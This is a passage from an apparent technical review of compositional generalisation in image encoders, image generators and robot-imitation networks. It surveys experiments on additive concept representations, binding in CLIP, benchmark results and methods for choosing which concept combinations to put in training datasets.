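| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 medium | 66% |
| SDXL | 50% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 49% |

This fits the idea that a generator has to represent each concept in a readable way to combine them. But the concepts may also be readable because the model combined them successfully. The classifiers used activations from several stages of generation, including the last. If a model fails to draw the zebra, its late activations may contain little trace of one because the zebra is missing from the picture. Using activations from only the earliest steps would be a better test, and changing the activations to see whether the picture improves would be better still.

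The test also provides little evidence about training data, because the researchers held combinations out from the classifiers, not from the generators, and did not examine the generators' training sets.

### When an unseen combination is not new

Both the target networks and the colour grids have parts that combine in no particular order. Results are less encouraging when order matters. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to apply sequences of operations, such as "move up, then rotate", to coloured objects on a grid. Their generator offers 28 operations, and each experiment used 100,000 training examples. The networks did well on familiar sequences but consistently failed on new sequences of the same operations. Larger networks were not much better. This is consistent with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that size helped only when there were enough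 distinct training tasks.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found a reason to distrust some of the successes as well. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. In the simplest version, each of six functions replaced every letter with another according to a fixed table. The six functions can be applied in 720 orders, and training included 576 (80%).

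Models that saw only the final strings during training scored 0% on the other 144 orders. They could memorise the overall replacement table for each training order, but those tables are useless for a new order. With more examples of each training order, they became more accurate on new strings in those orders but still scored 0% on new orders. A transformer with 12 layers instead of three showed similar trends. Models that also saw the result of each step during training were nearly perfect on new orders.

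The final-output models also became nearly perfect when the researchers added a seventh function that does nothing. Because that function could go in any of seven positions, each sequence then had six others with the same effect. A random split put some of these equivalents in training, so the "unseen" sequences did not require the models to compute anything new.

In a second version, the functions included sorting the letters and keeping only the vowels, which can also produce the same result in different orders. Accuracy on unseen sequences rose from about 0% when none had an equivalent in training to 78% when all of them did. These figures depend on what counts as equivalent. In a separate comparison, Pruthi and colleagues tested sequences with no equivalent in training under several definitions:

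| Two sequences count as equivalent if they agree on at least | Accuracy with no equivalent in training |
|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 95% | 84% |

The models almost always fail under the loosest definition, where a test sequence has almost nothing in common with any training sequence. Under the strictest definition, a test sequence can agree with a training sequence on up to 95% of strings, so the models could score well by reusing answers from a similar training sequence.

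Pruthi and colleagues conclude that many positive results for models trained only on final outputs may be due to the design of the benchmarks. Their warning applies to image experiments when two cells of a grid describe the same picture. In the grid of realistic objects that Jeong and colleagues used, a model that has learned "bicycle, couch" may need to learn nothing new for "couch, bicycle". A grid of colours and shapes has no such duplicates. Redhardt and colleagues rule out exact duplicates by requiring any two different tasks to have different targets.

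Pruthi and colleagues also varied what they call module coverage, which is how often each function appears in each position or next to each other function. They made some functions common in a position during training but rare in that position during testing. Accuracy fell steadily as the training and test distributions moved apart, including for models that were shown every step.

Skewing the positions also left fewer distinct sequences to train on, only 50 instead of 360 in the most extreme case. To separate the effects, the researchers trained other models on equally few sequences without the skew. For letter replacement, the skew caused nearly all the loss. For the more varied functions, the skew and the smaller number of sequences both contributed.

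## What large pretrained encoders and image generators can combine

Networks trained from scratch developed additive features only when their training sets covered most of the grid. Web datasets lack most possible combinations, but they pair every common concept with many others, so training on them might produce additive features anyway. Researchers can check this by freezing an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a vector, and examining its vectors for images with known concepts.

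### Concept vectors from two partners per value

Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested four fixed encoders. One was a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Another ResNet-50 and the larger DINOv2 came from the DINO family, which is trained on images without labels or captions. The fourth was CLIP.

The first test applied their proof about two partners per value. They used only the training combinations at k = 2 to solve for one vector per concept value, then labeled images of unseen combinations with these vectors. If the features were exactly additive, every label would be right.

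No encoder reached that, but the best one exceeded 90% on at least one concept in every dataset. All four encoders exceeded 90% on the backgrounds in PUG. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on size, shape and orientation. On the MPI3D photographs, all of them were almost perfect on colour and worse on shape. Pretraining therefore produces additive features for some concepts but not for others.

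"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than in the experiments with networks trained from scratch. The combinations were new to the classifier, but CLIP's web training data may well have included red digits. The test measures how an encoder arranges its features, and it can't show whether the encoder itself generalised.

In a second test, the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on the fixed features. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations of FunnySprites, first for a linear classifier and then for a small non-linear network.

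| Encoder | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| DINOv2 | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Every encoder benefited from more combinations. DINOv2 rose from 70% to 95% with the non-linear classifier, though part of the rise may be due to the test getting smaller. The linear classifiers levelled off at lower scores, so the encoders represented some of the information about shape and colour in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use.

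A ResNet-50 trained from scratch did better than the linear classifier on CLIP's features, reaching 80.1% at the same 93% coverage. The abstract shapes in FunnySprites have no names, so captions could hardly have taught CLIP to tell them apart. Uselis and colleagues conclude that pretraining is no substitute for diverse data. That conclusion fits the results for unfamiliar shapes well, but for colours and backgrounds, seeing each value with two partners was often nearly enough for models to generalise to new combinations.

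### What perfect generalisation would require

In their 2026 paper on linear, orthogonal representations, Uselis and colleagues ask the reverse question: if a model does generalise to every combination, what must its features look like? They consider a fixed encoder with one linear classifier per concept, and they set three conditions:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination, some region of the vector space receives exactly those labels.
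- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: retraining on a different permitted set leaves the predicted probabilities for every image unchanged.

The theorem covers c concepts with two values each. It holds if the permitted sets are all those with 2^(c−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Each value occurs in exactly half of the combinations, so any set of this size includes both values of every concept. The theorem also holds for sets of 1 + c combinations, made up of a base combination and c others that each change a different concept. With three concepts, there are eight possible combinations, and the first kind of set contains five of them and the second contains four.

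Under standard training, the three conditions require the features to be additive, and changes in different concepts must shift the features in perpendicular directions. The converse also holds in this setting, so such features are enough for perfect generalisation.

The proof uses the known fact that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, continued training with gradient descent moves its boundary towards the one that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples nearest that boundary, called *support vectors*, determine where it lies.

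Suppose the concepts are colour and shape. Stability requires the boundary to stay the same whichever combinations are in the training set, which is possible only if every combination is a support vector. All red objects are then equally far from the colour boundary, so turning a red cube into a red sphere moves its features parallel to that boundary. Changing the colour moves them perpendicular to it. The two changes are therefore at right angles, and the colour change is the same for cubes and spheres, so the features are additive.

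A small example shows how much stability matters. The red cube is at (0, 0), the blue cube at (4, 0), the red sphere at (0, 3) and the blue sphere at (4, 3). Whichever object we leave out of training, the line that separates cubes from spheres with the widest margin is horizontal, at height 1.5.

If we move both spheres one unit to the right, to (1, 3) and (5, 3), the features are still additive, but the angle between the change in color and the change in shape is about 72 degrees. The shape boundary is still horizontal if we leave out the blue sphere, but it slopes if we leave out the red one. Even so, for either concept, a classifier trained on any three of the objects labels the fourth correctly.

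Right angles and additivity are thus necessary for identical probabilities but not for correct answers. For example, moving one of the four points slightly would break additivity without changing any label. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately. Their theorem also assumes a fixed encoder with only the classifiers changing, whereas a real encoder learns its features from one particular dataset.

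The paper also proves that an encoder needs at least as many dimensions as concepts, regardless of how many values each concept has. For example, 20 sizes can lie in order along one direction and 20 positions along another, which gives 400 separate regions in two dimensions. A CLIP model with 512 dimensions therefore has room for many concepts, but not for everything a caption might mention.

### How close existing encoders come

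Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in many versions of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They first removed the directions that carried no information about the concepts and rescaled the rest so that a few strong directions couldn't dominate. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, and every model beat the baseline on every dataset.

In the trained models, the directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12. The average was 0.32 in a CLIP model with random weights, so training had brought the directions much closer to perpendicular.

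To compare this structure with performance, the researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Encoders with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations, and this held when the share used for training ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, so a better encoder may have both a higher R² and higher accuracy for other reasons, and nobody tested this by making one encoder more additive while keeping everything else the same.

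### Why CLIP confuses which object is red

These tests use one object at a time. When a picture contains two objects, CLIP recognises their colours and shapes but often can't match the picture to the caption that pairs them correctly. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh's study of binding shows that CLIP's vectors do contain the information about which colour goes with which shape.

A pretrained encoder's vector for a scene of two objects is roughly the sum of two object vectors. In photorealistic scenes of coloured animals, such sums predicted the scene vectors with an R² of 0.75, or 0.84 with separate vectors for the two positions. For a network with random weights, the figures were 0.47 and 0.53 respectively, so only part of this structure comes from training.

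The researchers could also edit a rendered scene of simple shapes by subtracting one object's vector from the scene's vector and adding another's. When the two objects in the scene had no colour or shape in common, the existing scene nearest to the result was always the intended one, but when they shared a colour or shape, this was true only 38% of the time.

A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors identified the objects in 96% of scenes. After the researchers subtracted the vectors for the individual colours and animals, a new classifier recognised those concepts only 5% of the time but still identified the objects 85% of the time. The vector for a red dog therefore contains information beyond "red" plus "dog". Caption vectors contain similar additional information.

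However, the extra parts in the image and the caption need to match. The researchers argue that CLIP builds these parts by such an irregular rule that its two encoders are unlikely to produce matching ones for new objects. As evidence, they trained a small network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes. For scenes made of held-out objects, its best predictions contained the right concepts 97% of the time but the right objects only 17%. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

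This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The picture datasets had only 24 or 96 kinds of object, and the networks the same researchers trained from scratch needed about 200 of 400. A regular rule could exist without showing up in so few examples.

### Binding by multiplication

The networks trained from scratch learned to bind once training covered between 30% and 50% of the possible objects. Their vectors fit a simple formula that adds up the concept values and then adds a product of them. To see why a product helps, let red and cube be +1, and blue and sphere be −1:

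| Scene | Sum of colours | Sum of shapes | Sum of colour × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube and blue sphere | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| red sphere and blue cube | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first two sums are the same for both scenes, and only the products differ. The rule also works for new objects, because a network that has learned one number for each colour and each shape can multiply the numbers for any pair.

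The best-fitting formula multiplied the two objects' values together. Across about 500 networks trained with different settings, it tended to fit better when the network was better at recognising new objects. When the researchers fitted it to CLIP and DINOv2, object recognition stayed near zero. The main networks read symbols, but the formula also fitted networks trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even when the pictures contained noise and overlapping objects.

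Low coverage may not be the only reason CLIP lacks such a rule. The networks trained from scratch had to reject objects with swapped values during training. CLIP rarely has to distinguish a web caption such as "a red car and a blue house" from "a blue car and a red house", so it can usually find the right caption without binding each color to its object. The study did not test whether high coverage would be enough without the swapped examples.

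A product is also the kind of non-additive part that the theorem rules out. Suppose an object's features are its colour number, its shape number and their product. The four objects are then equally far apart, and a widest-gap colour classifier trained on three of them misclassifies the fourth. If we halve the product, the classifier classifies the fourth correctly. A single vector can therefore support both kinds of generalisation, but only approximately and if the product isn't too large.

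### Eight released image generators

For image generators, Sethi and colleagues tested whether eight released models could control a single property. The prompts asked for red circles on a white background, with a stated count from 1 to 10, one of nine positions or one of six diameters, or for an arrow in one of eight directions. Sizes had to be within 25% of the request and angles within 22.5 degrees. These are five of the eight:

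| Generator | Position | Rotation | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2% | 31.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| PixArt-Σ | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 22.8% |

FLUX.2 klein, the best of the eight models overall, usually put the circle in the right place but drew the right number of circles only 58% of the time. None of the eight did better than chance on size. When the requested diameter grew by 10% of the picture's width, the circle grew by less than 1%.

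The text encoder may be part of the reason. When CLIP-encoded sentences replaced numbers as the input to a small model that Sethi and colleagues trained, its accuracy on angles between those in the training data fell from 100% to 60.9%. Its accuracy on sizes fell similarly. Such a model has learned what particular phrases mean, but not that 40% lies between 30% and 50%.

The eight models did not include the leading commercial systems, and the prompts tested single values instead of new combinations. A model that fails to draw seven circles will also fail on "seven blue circles", but the second failure doesn't show whether the model can combine number and color.

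### What the leading generators can do in late 2026

The leading generators now handle ordinary prompts with several objects and attributes well. Scores on GenEval, which *FiRe* (2026) describes as 550 prompts testing things such as two objects, counts and colours, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. The test is no longer hard enough to separate the best models. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warns that rankings on GenEval and on DPG-Bench, a test with longer prompts, can differ a lot from human preferences.

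Human ratings also show rapid progress. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored pictures from 1 to 10 on how well they matched their prompts. GPT Image 1 received 5.48 and GPT Image 2 8.96, the highest of 18 models. Google's Nano Banana 2.0 and Nano Banana Pro were close behind with 8.76 and 8.65.

Long descriptions are a harder test. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested image generators on the 48 most complicated descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. Language models graded the images, giving partial credit for each requirement. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while two other systems scored about 65. The top two lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted objects.

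Those prompts describe real photographs, so they contain many parts but few strange combinations. One exception is a mailbox shaped like a car, with four black and yellow tyres. Nano Banana Pro and Hunyuan 3.0 drew it, while FLUX.2 and Ideogram 3.0 drew ordinary mailboxes with wheels.

For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for prompts that the best systems still get wrong. Their 801 prompts include requests for 23 dice that add up to 131, a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and a football team that celebrates finishing last. In the strict score, a picture counts only if it meets every hard requirement.

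| System | All prompts | Counterfactual scenes | Quantity and precision | Unstated calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 58.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | 33.0 | 33.0 | 24.3 | 55.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 | 17.1 | 38.1 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 24.1 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

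These scores are low partly by design, so they don't mean that Nano Banana Pro fails on three-quarters of unusual requests. Many of the prompts test arithmetic, physics or exact measurement more than new combinations. The counterfactual scenes come closest to what the blue cube tests, and Nano Banana Pro did somewhat better on them than on the benchmark as a whole.

The top system in the table, GPT-6 Astra, is a language model. In this test it writes a program that draws the picture instead of generating pixels. A program can repeat a drawing command 35 times, so exact quantities are much easier to produce. The pictures match their prompts better but look less attractive.

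### What a correct picture says about the training data

If a leading generator draws a convincing blue cube, or even a much stranger combination, we can credit compositional generalisation only if we know that the combination was missing from its training data. Companies don't usually publish those data. As Sethi and colleagues point out, benchmark scores for such models can't distinguish generalisation from retrieval of familiar patterns.

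Even an odd prompt may describe a combination that was in the model's training data. The web now contains many pictures made by earlier generators, including pictures of things that nobody could photograph. Developers can also train on synthetic scenes or on prompts like those in a public benchmark. Hu and colleagues found that each new GPT-Image model scored higher than the last, from 5.2 to 14.9 over four versions, while open-weight models showed mixed progress. They suggest that the open-weight models may not have been trained on such difficult cases. Better training data, a larger network or better handling of prompts could each produce such an improvement.

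Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model may have been trained on many images of football teams celebrating and many of teams losing, and still get the scoreboard wrong.

*Recaptioning* could help without changing the pictures. It replaces the web captions of training images with fuller descriptions written by another model, so "bus" might become "a red bus beside a grey wall". A generator could then learn about red and walls, as well as buses, from the same picture. But recaptioning can't supply a combination that no picture shows, and none of these benchmarks measures its effect.

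The effect of rewriting prompts with a language model is easier to measure. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. The image model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with no change to the model itself. Most of the largest gains were on prompts that required a calculation. A language model can work out which numbers should be on the 23 dice, so the image model only has to draw them. It could also turn a compressed, unusual request into a list of familiar parts. But rewriting prompts with PromptEnhancer, a model made for this purpose, had almost no effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites lowered the strict score for spatial reasoning from 18.4 to 12.5.

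A language model can also serve as the text encoder, which supplies the vectors that guide the picture. In Chang and colleagues' tests, T5 was better than CLIP's text encoder at capturing which object was on top. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), a change to the text conditioning of Qwen-Image raised its average score on four kinds of many-part prompt from 78.5 to 84.8, and its score on prompts with several relations between objects from 80.0 to 87.7. Some failures to combine concepts may therefore come from how the model represents the prompt, and training on more pictures of new combinations would not necessarily fix them.

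## Choosing which combinations to put in a dataset

When missing combinations are the problem, dataset builders have to choose which ones to add, because adding all of them would be impractical. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such a choice in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. A simulated robot arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four coloured buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. A network learned to control the arm by imitating demonstrations.

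After training on 16 tasks, chosen to include every pair of values, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48. After training on all 64, it succeeded in 78.6%, but that figure doesn't measure performance on new combinations because the robot had practised every task. With the smaller set, the robot therefore did almost as well on tasks it had never practised.

A second test trained the robot on human demonstrations of 9 of 27 tasks. The robot succeeded in 13.0% of attempts at unseen tasks and 11.7% of attempts at training tasks. The rates are similar, but we can learn little from them about how well the robot combines tasks, because it usually failed even at those it was trained on.

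### Sixteen tasks that contain every pair

A set like this is easy to build by hand. Number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, and choose the button with the rule

button = object + container, modulo 4

where "modulo 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. Object 2 and container 3 add up to 5, so they go with button 1. Each cell below is one task, and the number in it is the button.

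| | container 0 | container 1 | container 2 | container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every object is paired with every container, because each of these pairs has its own cell. Every row contains all four buttons, so every object is also paired with every button. Every column contains all four buttons too, so every container is paired with every button. Each of the 48 pairs appears exactly once. No smaller set could include them all, because there are 16 pairs of object and container and each task shows only one. Sixteen tasks picked at random would include about 33 of the 48 pairs on average.

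Statisticians call a set of combinations an *orthogonal array* if every pair of values occurs equally often. A *covering array* only has to include every pair at least once.

Wang and colleagues trained robots on 55 subsets of the 64 tasks. When the number of training tasks was the same, robots usually did better on an unseen task if more of its three pairs had occurred in training. The effect was largest for subsets of 12 tasks or fewer.

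An orthogonal array of this size still contains a shortcut. Neither the object nor the container alone gives any information about the button, but together they determine it. A network could therefore learn to infer the button from the object and container and ignore the button instruction. It would then press the wrong button in all 48 unseen tasks. The 78.2% success rate shows that the robot mostly didn't do this, perhaps because following the button instruction is a simpler rule to learn.

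### How the number grows

The saving is larger with more concepts. With five values each, the first two concepts have 25 combinations. Four more concepts can follow the rules first + second, first + 2 × second, first + 3 × second and first + 4 × second, all modulo 5. The same 25 combinations then include every pair of values among all six concepts, out of 15,625 possible combinations. (This particular trick needs a prime number of values. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × second is always 0 or 2.)

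Beyond a certain number of concepts, n² combinations are no longer enough, but the number needed still grows slowly. Suppose we draw N combinations at random from c concepts with n values each. The chance that all of them miss a particular pair of values is (1 − 1/n²)^N, so the expected number of missing pairs is

[c(c − 1)/2] × n² × (1 − 1/n²)^N

Once N is large enough to bring this below one, at least one set of N combinations must include every pair. The same argument works for triples. For concepts with ten values each, it gives these numbers:

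| Concepts | Possible combinations | Enough for every pair | Enough for every triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10^6 | 728 | 9,899 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 981 | 13,940 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 1,305 | 18,892 |

A carefully planned set can be smaller, though it needs at least 100 combinations for pairs and 1,000 for triples. Going from 6 to 100 concepts less than doubles the number of combinations needed, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Moving from pairs to triples increases it much more.

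### When three values interact

Covering every pair is not enough if three values together have an effect that no two of them have. Suppose a dataset contains white cats on snow in clear weather, white cats on grass in fog, and black dogs on snow in fog. It includes every pair from "white cat", "snow" and "fog". But a white cat on snow in fog has almost no visible outline, and none of the training pictures shows this effect. With only three concepts, covering every triple means including every combination. Wang and colleagues expect that longer robot tasks may need coverage of triples or larger groups.

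Builders who know which concepts interact can devote more of the dataset to combinations of them. In another robot task, the arm had to put away two objects in different containers, but the instructions named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on the instruction about the second. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 and reduced the number of pairs of first object and second container from 12 to 4. With fewer pairs, the robot did worse on unseen tasks and more often put the first object into the container meant for the second. It did better on familiar tasks because it had more demonstrations of each pair.

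### Why the shape experiments favoured more coverage

With few demonstrations in total, the 16-task set beat the full set of 64, and the gap narrowed as the researchers added demonstrations. This seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment on shapes and colours, in which more coverage helped at every budget.

The main difference is whether the dataset includes every pair of concepts. A grid of shapes and colours has only two concepts, so every missing cell is a missing pair, and at 75% coverage a quarter of the pairs are absent. The robot's 16 tasks are only 25% of the combinations, but they include all the pairs. The remaining 48 tasks add new triples, which apparently matter little when the three instructions are independent.

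The robot results agree with those for shapes up to 16 tasks. In one comparison with the total number of demonstrations fixed, success on unseen tasks was 0.8% after training on 4 tasks, 23.9% after 8 and 82.3% after 16. In a simpler task with only objects and containers, success levelled off at about 8 of the 16 combinations, so a dataset doesn't always need to cover every pair.

The robot also had fewer examples of each combination. The comparisons used at most 1,200 demonstrations in total, or 75 per task for 16 tasks and fewer than 19 per task for 64. Picking up and placing an object takes many correct movements, so extra demonstrations of the same task can still teach the robot something. Sethi and colleagues' models had at least 208 nearly identical pictures of each combination. A sensible plan would therefore cover the pairs first, then use the remaining examples for either the individual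 skills or the larger combinations, whichever is weaker.

### Balancing concepts in web data

People who build web datasets start with pictures that already exist, so they can't fill in a grid this way. Most of their methods balance how often each concept occurs, as *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* recommends.

MetaCLIP, a widely used method, sets a limit t for every concept. If a concept occurs in n captions and n is greater than t, each of those captions has a t/n chance of staying in the dataset because of that concept. Captions with rare concepts always stay. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a similar method for images with poor or missing captions. This method assigns concepts to images by comparing image and concept vectors, and it produced a balanced set of 85 million images.

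ByteDance Seed tested balancing on photographs of plant and animal species for its *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). All three models below trained on the same total amount of data, counting repeats.

| Training images | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 46 million at random | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| 46 million, at most 1,000 per species | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| 15 million, at most 100 per species, used three times | 60.3% | 89.4% |

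The first two training sets have the same number of images, so the 34-point gain on rare species comes from the choice of images. In the third set, rare species took up more of the training, but the score on common species fell by 19 points. The experiment changed how often single concept values appeared but didn't test new combinations. For its full model, ByteDance balanced the data partly by duplicating the captions of underrepresented subjects, such as certain kinds of food or landmarks. Duplicates raise a concept's frequency without adding combinations.

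Balancing can even remove combinations. Suppose two common words each occur in a million captions, but only ten captions contain both. With a limit of 20,000 captions per word, each word gives a caption a 2% chance of being kept. If either word is enough to keep it, the chance that at least one of the ten remains is only about one in three, unless some of them also contain a rarer word. In Qu and Xie's test, CLIP was least accurate on unusual pairs of common words like these.

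A method could instead balance pairs of concepts. *From Head to Tail* (2025), which studies training data for models that answer questions about images, counts both single objects and pairs of objects that appear together. These counts make it possible to protect rare pairs already in a dataset.

In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) replace a noun in each caption with a made-up word and measure how much worse the caption then matches the image. If the score barely changes, the match didn't depend on that noun. After removing poor matches, they kept half of a dataset of about 3 million images, choosing those whose scores fell most. A CLIP model trained on this half scored 1.91 points higher on a test of relations between objects than one trained on the full dataset, and 1.00 point higher than one trained on an equally large half chosen only by how well captions matched.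 The method favours captions in which several parts describe the picture, which may make the combinations already in the dataset easier to learn, but it doesn't balance concepts or count combinations.

### Balancing each batch

Balancing can also happen during training. In Ghosh, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*, a program draws 20,480 images at random and picks 4,096 of them for each training step. It scores every candidate by averaging the following over the concepts in the image:

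(t − n)/t + 1/F

Here t is the target number of images for the concept, n is the number in the batch that already show it, and F is the number of the 20,480 images that show it. If the target is 20 and the batch has 5, the first term is 0.75. A concept that has reached its target adds nothing.

The researchers compared this with random batches and with a MetaCLIP-style limit applied before training. The table shows the accuracy of one kind of CLIP model. "Rare concepts" is the test with eggnog and the wormsnake. "New captions" are descriptions that another model wrote from the image, its original caption and a list of detected objects.

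| Training method | ImageNet | Average of classification tests | Rare concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 17.3% | 28.2% | 5.1% |
| Limit before training | 18.2% | 26.9% | 5.3% |
| Balanced batches | 21.9% | 30.7% | 7.5% |
| Random batches, new captions | 21.7% | 33.0% | 5.9% |
| Balanced batches, new captions | 26.7% | 35.5% | 7.1% |

Every model processed 128 million examples, counting repeats. The limit left only 25.6 million different images, so the model saw each one five times, which may be why its average accuracy fell. With SigLIP, the same limit raised the average from 26.4% to 28.0%.

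Balanced batches change how often single concepts appear, but they don't deliberately select pairs of concepts. They may exclude some useful pairs, because once "person" has reached its limit, a picture of a person with a wormsnake can no longer enter the batch. The new captions can add combinations to the text, but not to the pictures.

Another version of the method picks the images with the most concepts. An image with eight objects shows 28 pairs, so this version probably raises the number of pairs the model is trained on. Average retrieval scores on the COCO and Flickr collections rose from 12.9% to 16.4%, and from 32.6% to 41.6% with new captions. Ghosh and colleagues did not separate familiar combinations from new ones, so the gain may come only from training on crowded scenes, which are common in these collections.

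### Collecting rare pairs

The most direct remedy is to find out which pairs are missing and collect images of them. Qu and Xie consider a dataset balanced over all combinations intractable, but pairs alone are more manageable. They count 236 million pairs of common words, which is fewer than the number of images in LAION-400M. An image that shows ten of the words contains 45 pairs, so in principle about 5 million images could be enough. This is only a lower limit, because real scenes don't contain arbitrary sets of ten things and many of the pairs make no sense. Triples would be much harder to cover, since there are about 1.7 trillion of them.

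Evidence on how well this would work is mixed. Qu and Xie's pasted objects barely helped CLIP on other kinds of pictures, and a few direct examples were not enough in Kempf and colleagues' experiments with styles.

Wang and colleagues first trained a robot on four of 64 tasks, each combining an object, a container and a button: object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. It did well on those four but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7%. Training from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations worked much less well. The tasks were no longer strictly new, but one demonstration is too little to teach a robot to grasp and place an object. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot already had the skills and had to learn which one each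 instruction called for.

The choice of examples mattered here too. With only 16 or 32 extra demonstrations, those from the orthogonal set helped more than those from random sets. But the extra training lowered success on the original four tasks, and it could also worsen the performance of a robot already trained on all 16 tasks of the orthogonal set.

### Synthetic captions and images

Developers can ask an image generator for any combination of concepts, but each combination has to be specified in a caption. They often have a language model write the captions, and it tends to describe ordinary scenes. In an example from *SynthCLIP* (2024), a request for a caption about a bird may produce "a bird is resting on a tree". "Tree" then becomes too common, so synthetic captions need balancing just as web captions do. For *PolyGen* (2026), researchers generated 100 million captions, removed duplicates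 and applied a limit of 30 per concept, which left 13.1 million.

Even a dataset meant to be diverse can miss many combinations. SynthCI-30M contains 30 million synthetic images designed to cover varied combinations of concepts, but it missed more of the combinations in the CLIP retrieval tests than the web datasets did. Those tests use ordinary photographs, which may favour web data. Still, the result shows that generating images doesn't automatically improve coverage of the combinations people photograph.

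Other researchers specify the change they want. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data*, Li and Li (2025) make pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as whether people are holding surfboards or shovels. Training CLIP on these pairs raised its average accuracy on four tests of compositional understanding by more than 8%. In *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) similarly add, change or remove parts of real pictures.

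These methods change the set of combinations, but they also give the model wrong answers that are hard to rule out, and both papers change how the model learns from its errors. Li and Li compare their model with the original CLIP, which had no extra training, so the two models were trained on different amounts of data. A fairer test of coverage would give a second model the same number of edited pictures of familiar combinations.

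### Practical obstacles

Nobody has a complete list of concepts. Udandarao and colleagues used 4,029, Ghosh and colleagues ended up with 12,253, and *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026), which describes training data for an image generator, uses more than 280,000 tags. Ghosh and colleagues' list gives about 75 million pairs and the tags give about 39 billion, so the same dataset could contain a large share of the pairs from one list and very few from another. The lists also leave things out. Ghosh and colleagues define concepts as objects that can be located in an image, so balancing them doesn't deliberately balance colour or style.

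Tagging errors are a bigger problem for pairs than for single concepts. Ghosh and colleagues found RAM++'s confidence scores unreliable on such a long list, so they checked its tags with a second model that locates each object. Suppose a dataset has a million pictures of bicycles, ten of which also show a bathtub. If the tagger wrongly reports a bathtub in one bicycle picture in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false examples of the pair and at most ten real ones. A tagger may also miss real examples, since image models are often worse at recognising objects in unusual combinations. Checking every image takes a lot of computation, but other projects can reuse the results.

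Some combinations can't be photographed because they are impossible, dangerous or too rare. This complicates covering arrays. With six concepts, each planned picture contains 15 pairs. If one of those pairs is impossible, the builder can't take the picture and has to fit the other 14 pairs into other pictures.

Generated images can fill some of these gaps, but generators tend to fail on the same rare combinations. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how they drift towards familiar pairings. A request for a dolphin with thorns, for example, may produce an ordinary dolphin. If that picture enters the training set with its original caption, it trains the model to ignore the word "thorns". Newer generators make fewer such mistakes, and Qu and Xie found that FLUX.1-dev produced realistic pictures even of unusual pairs.

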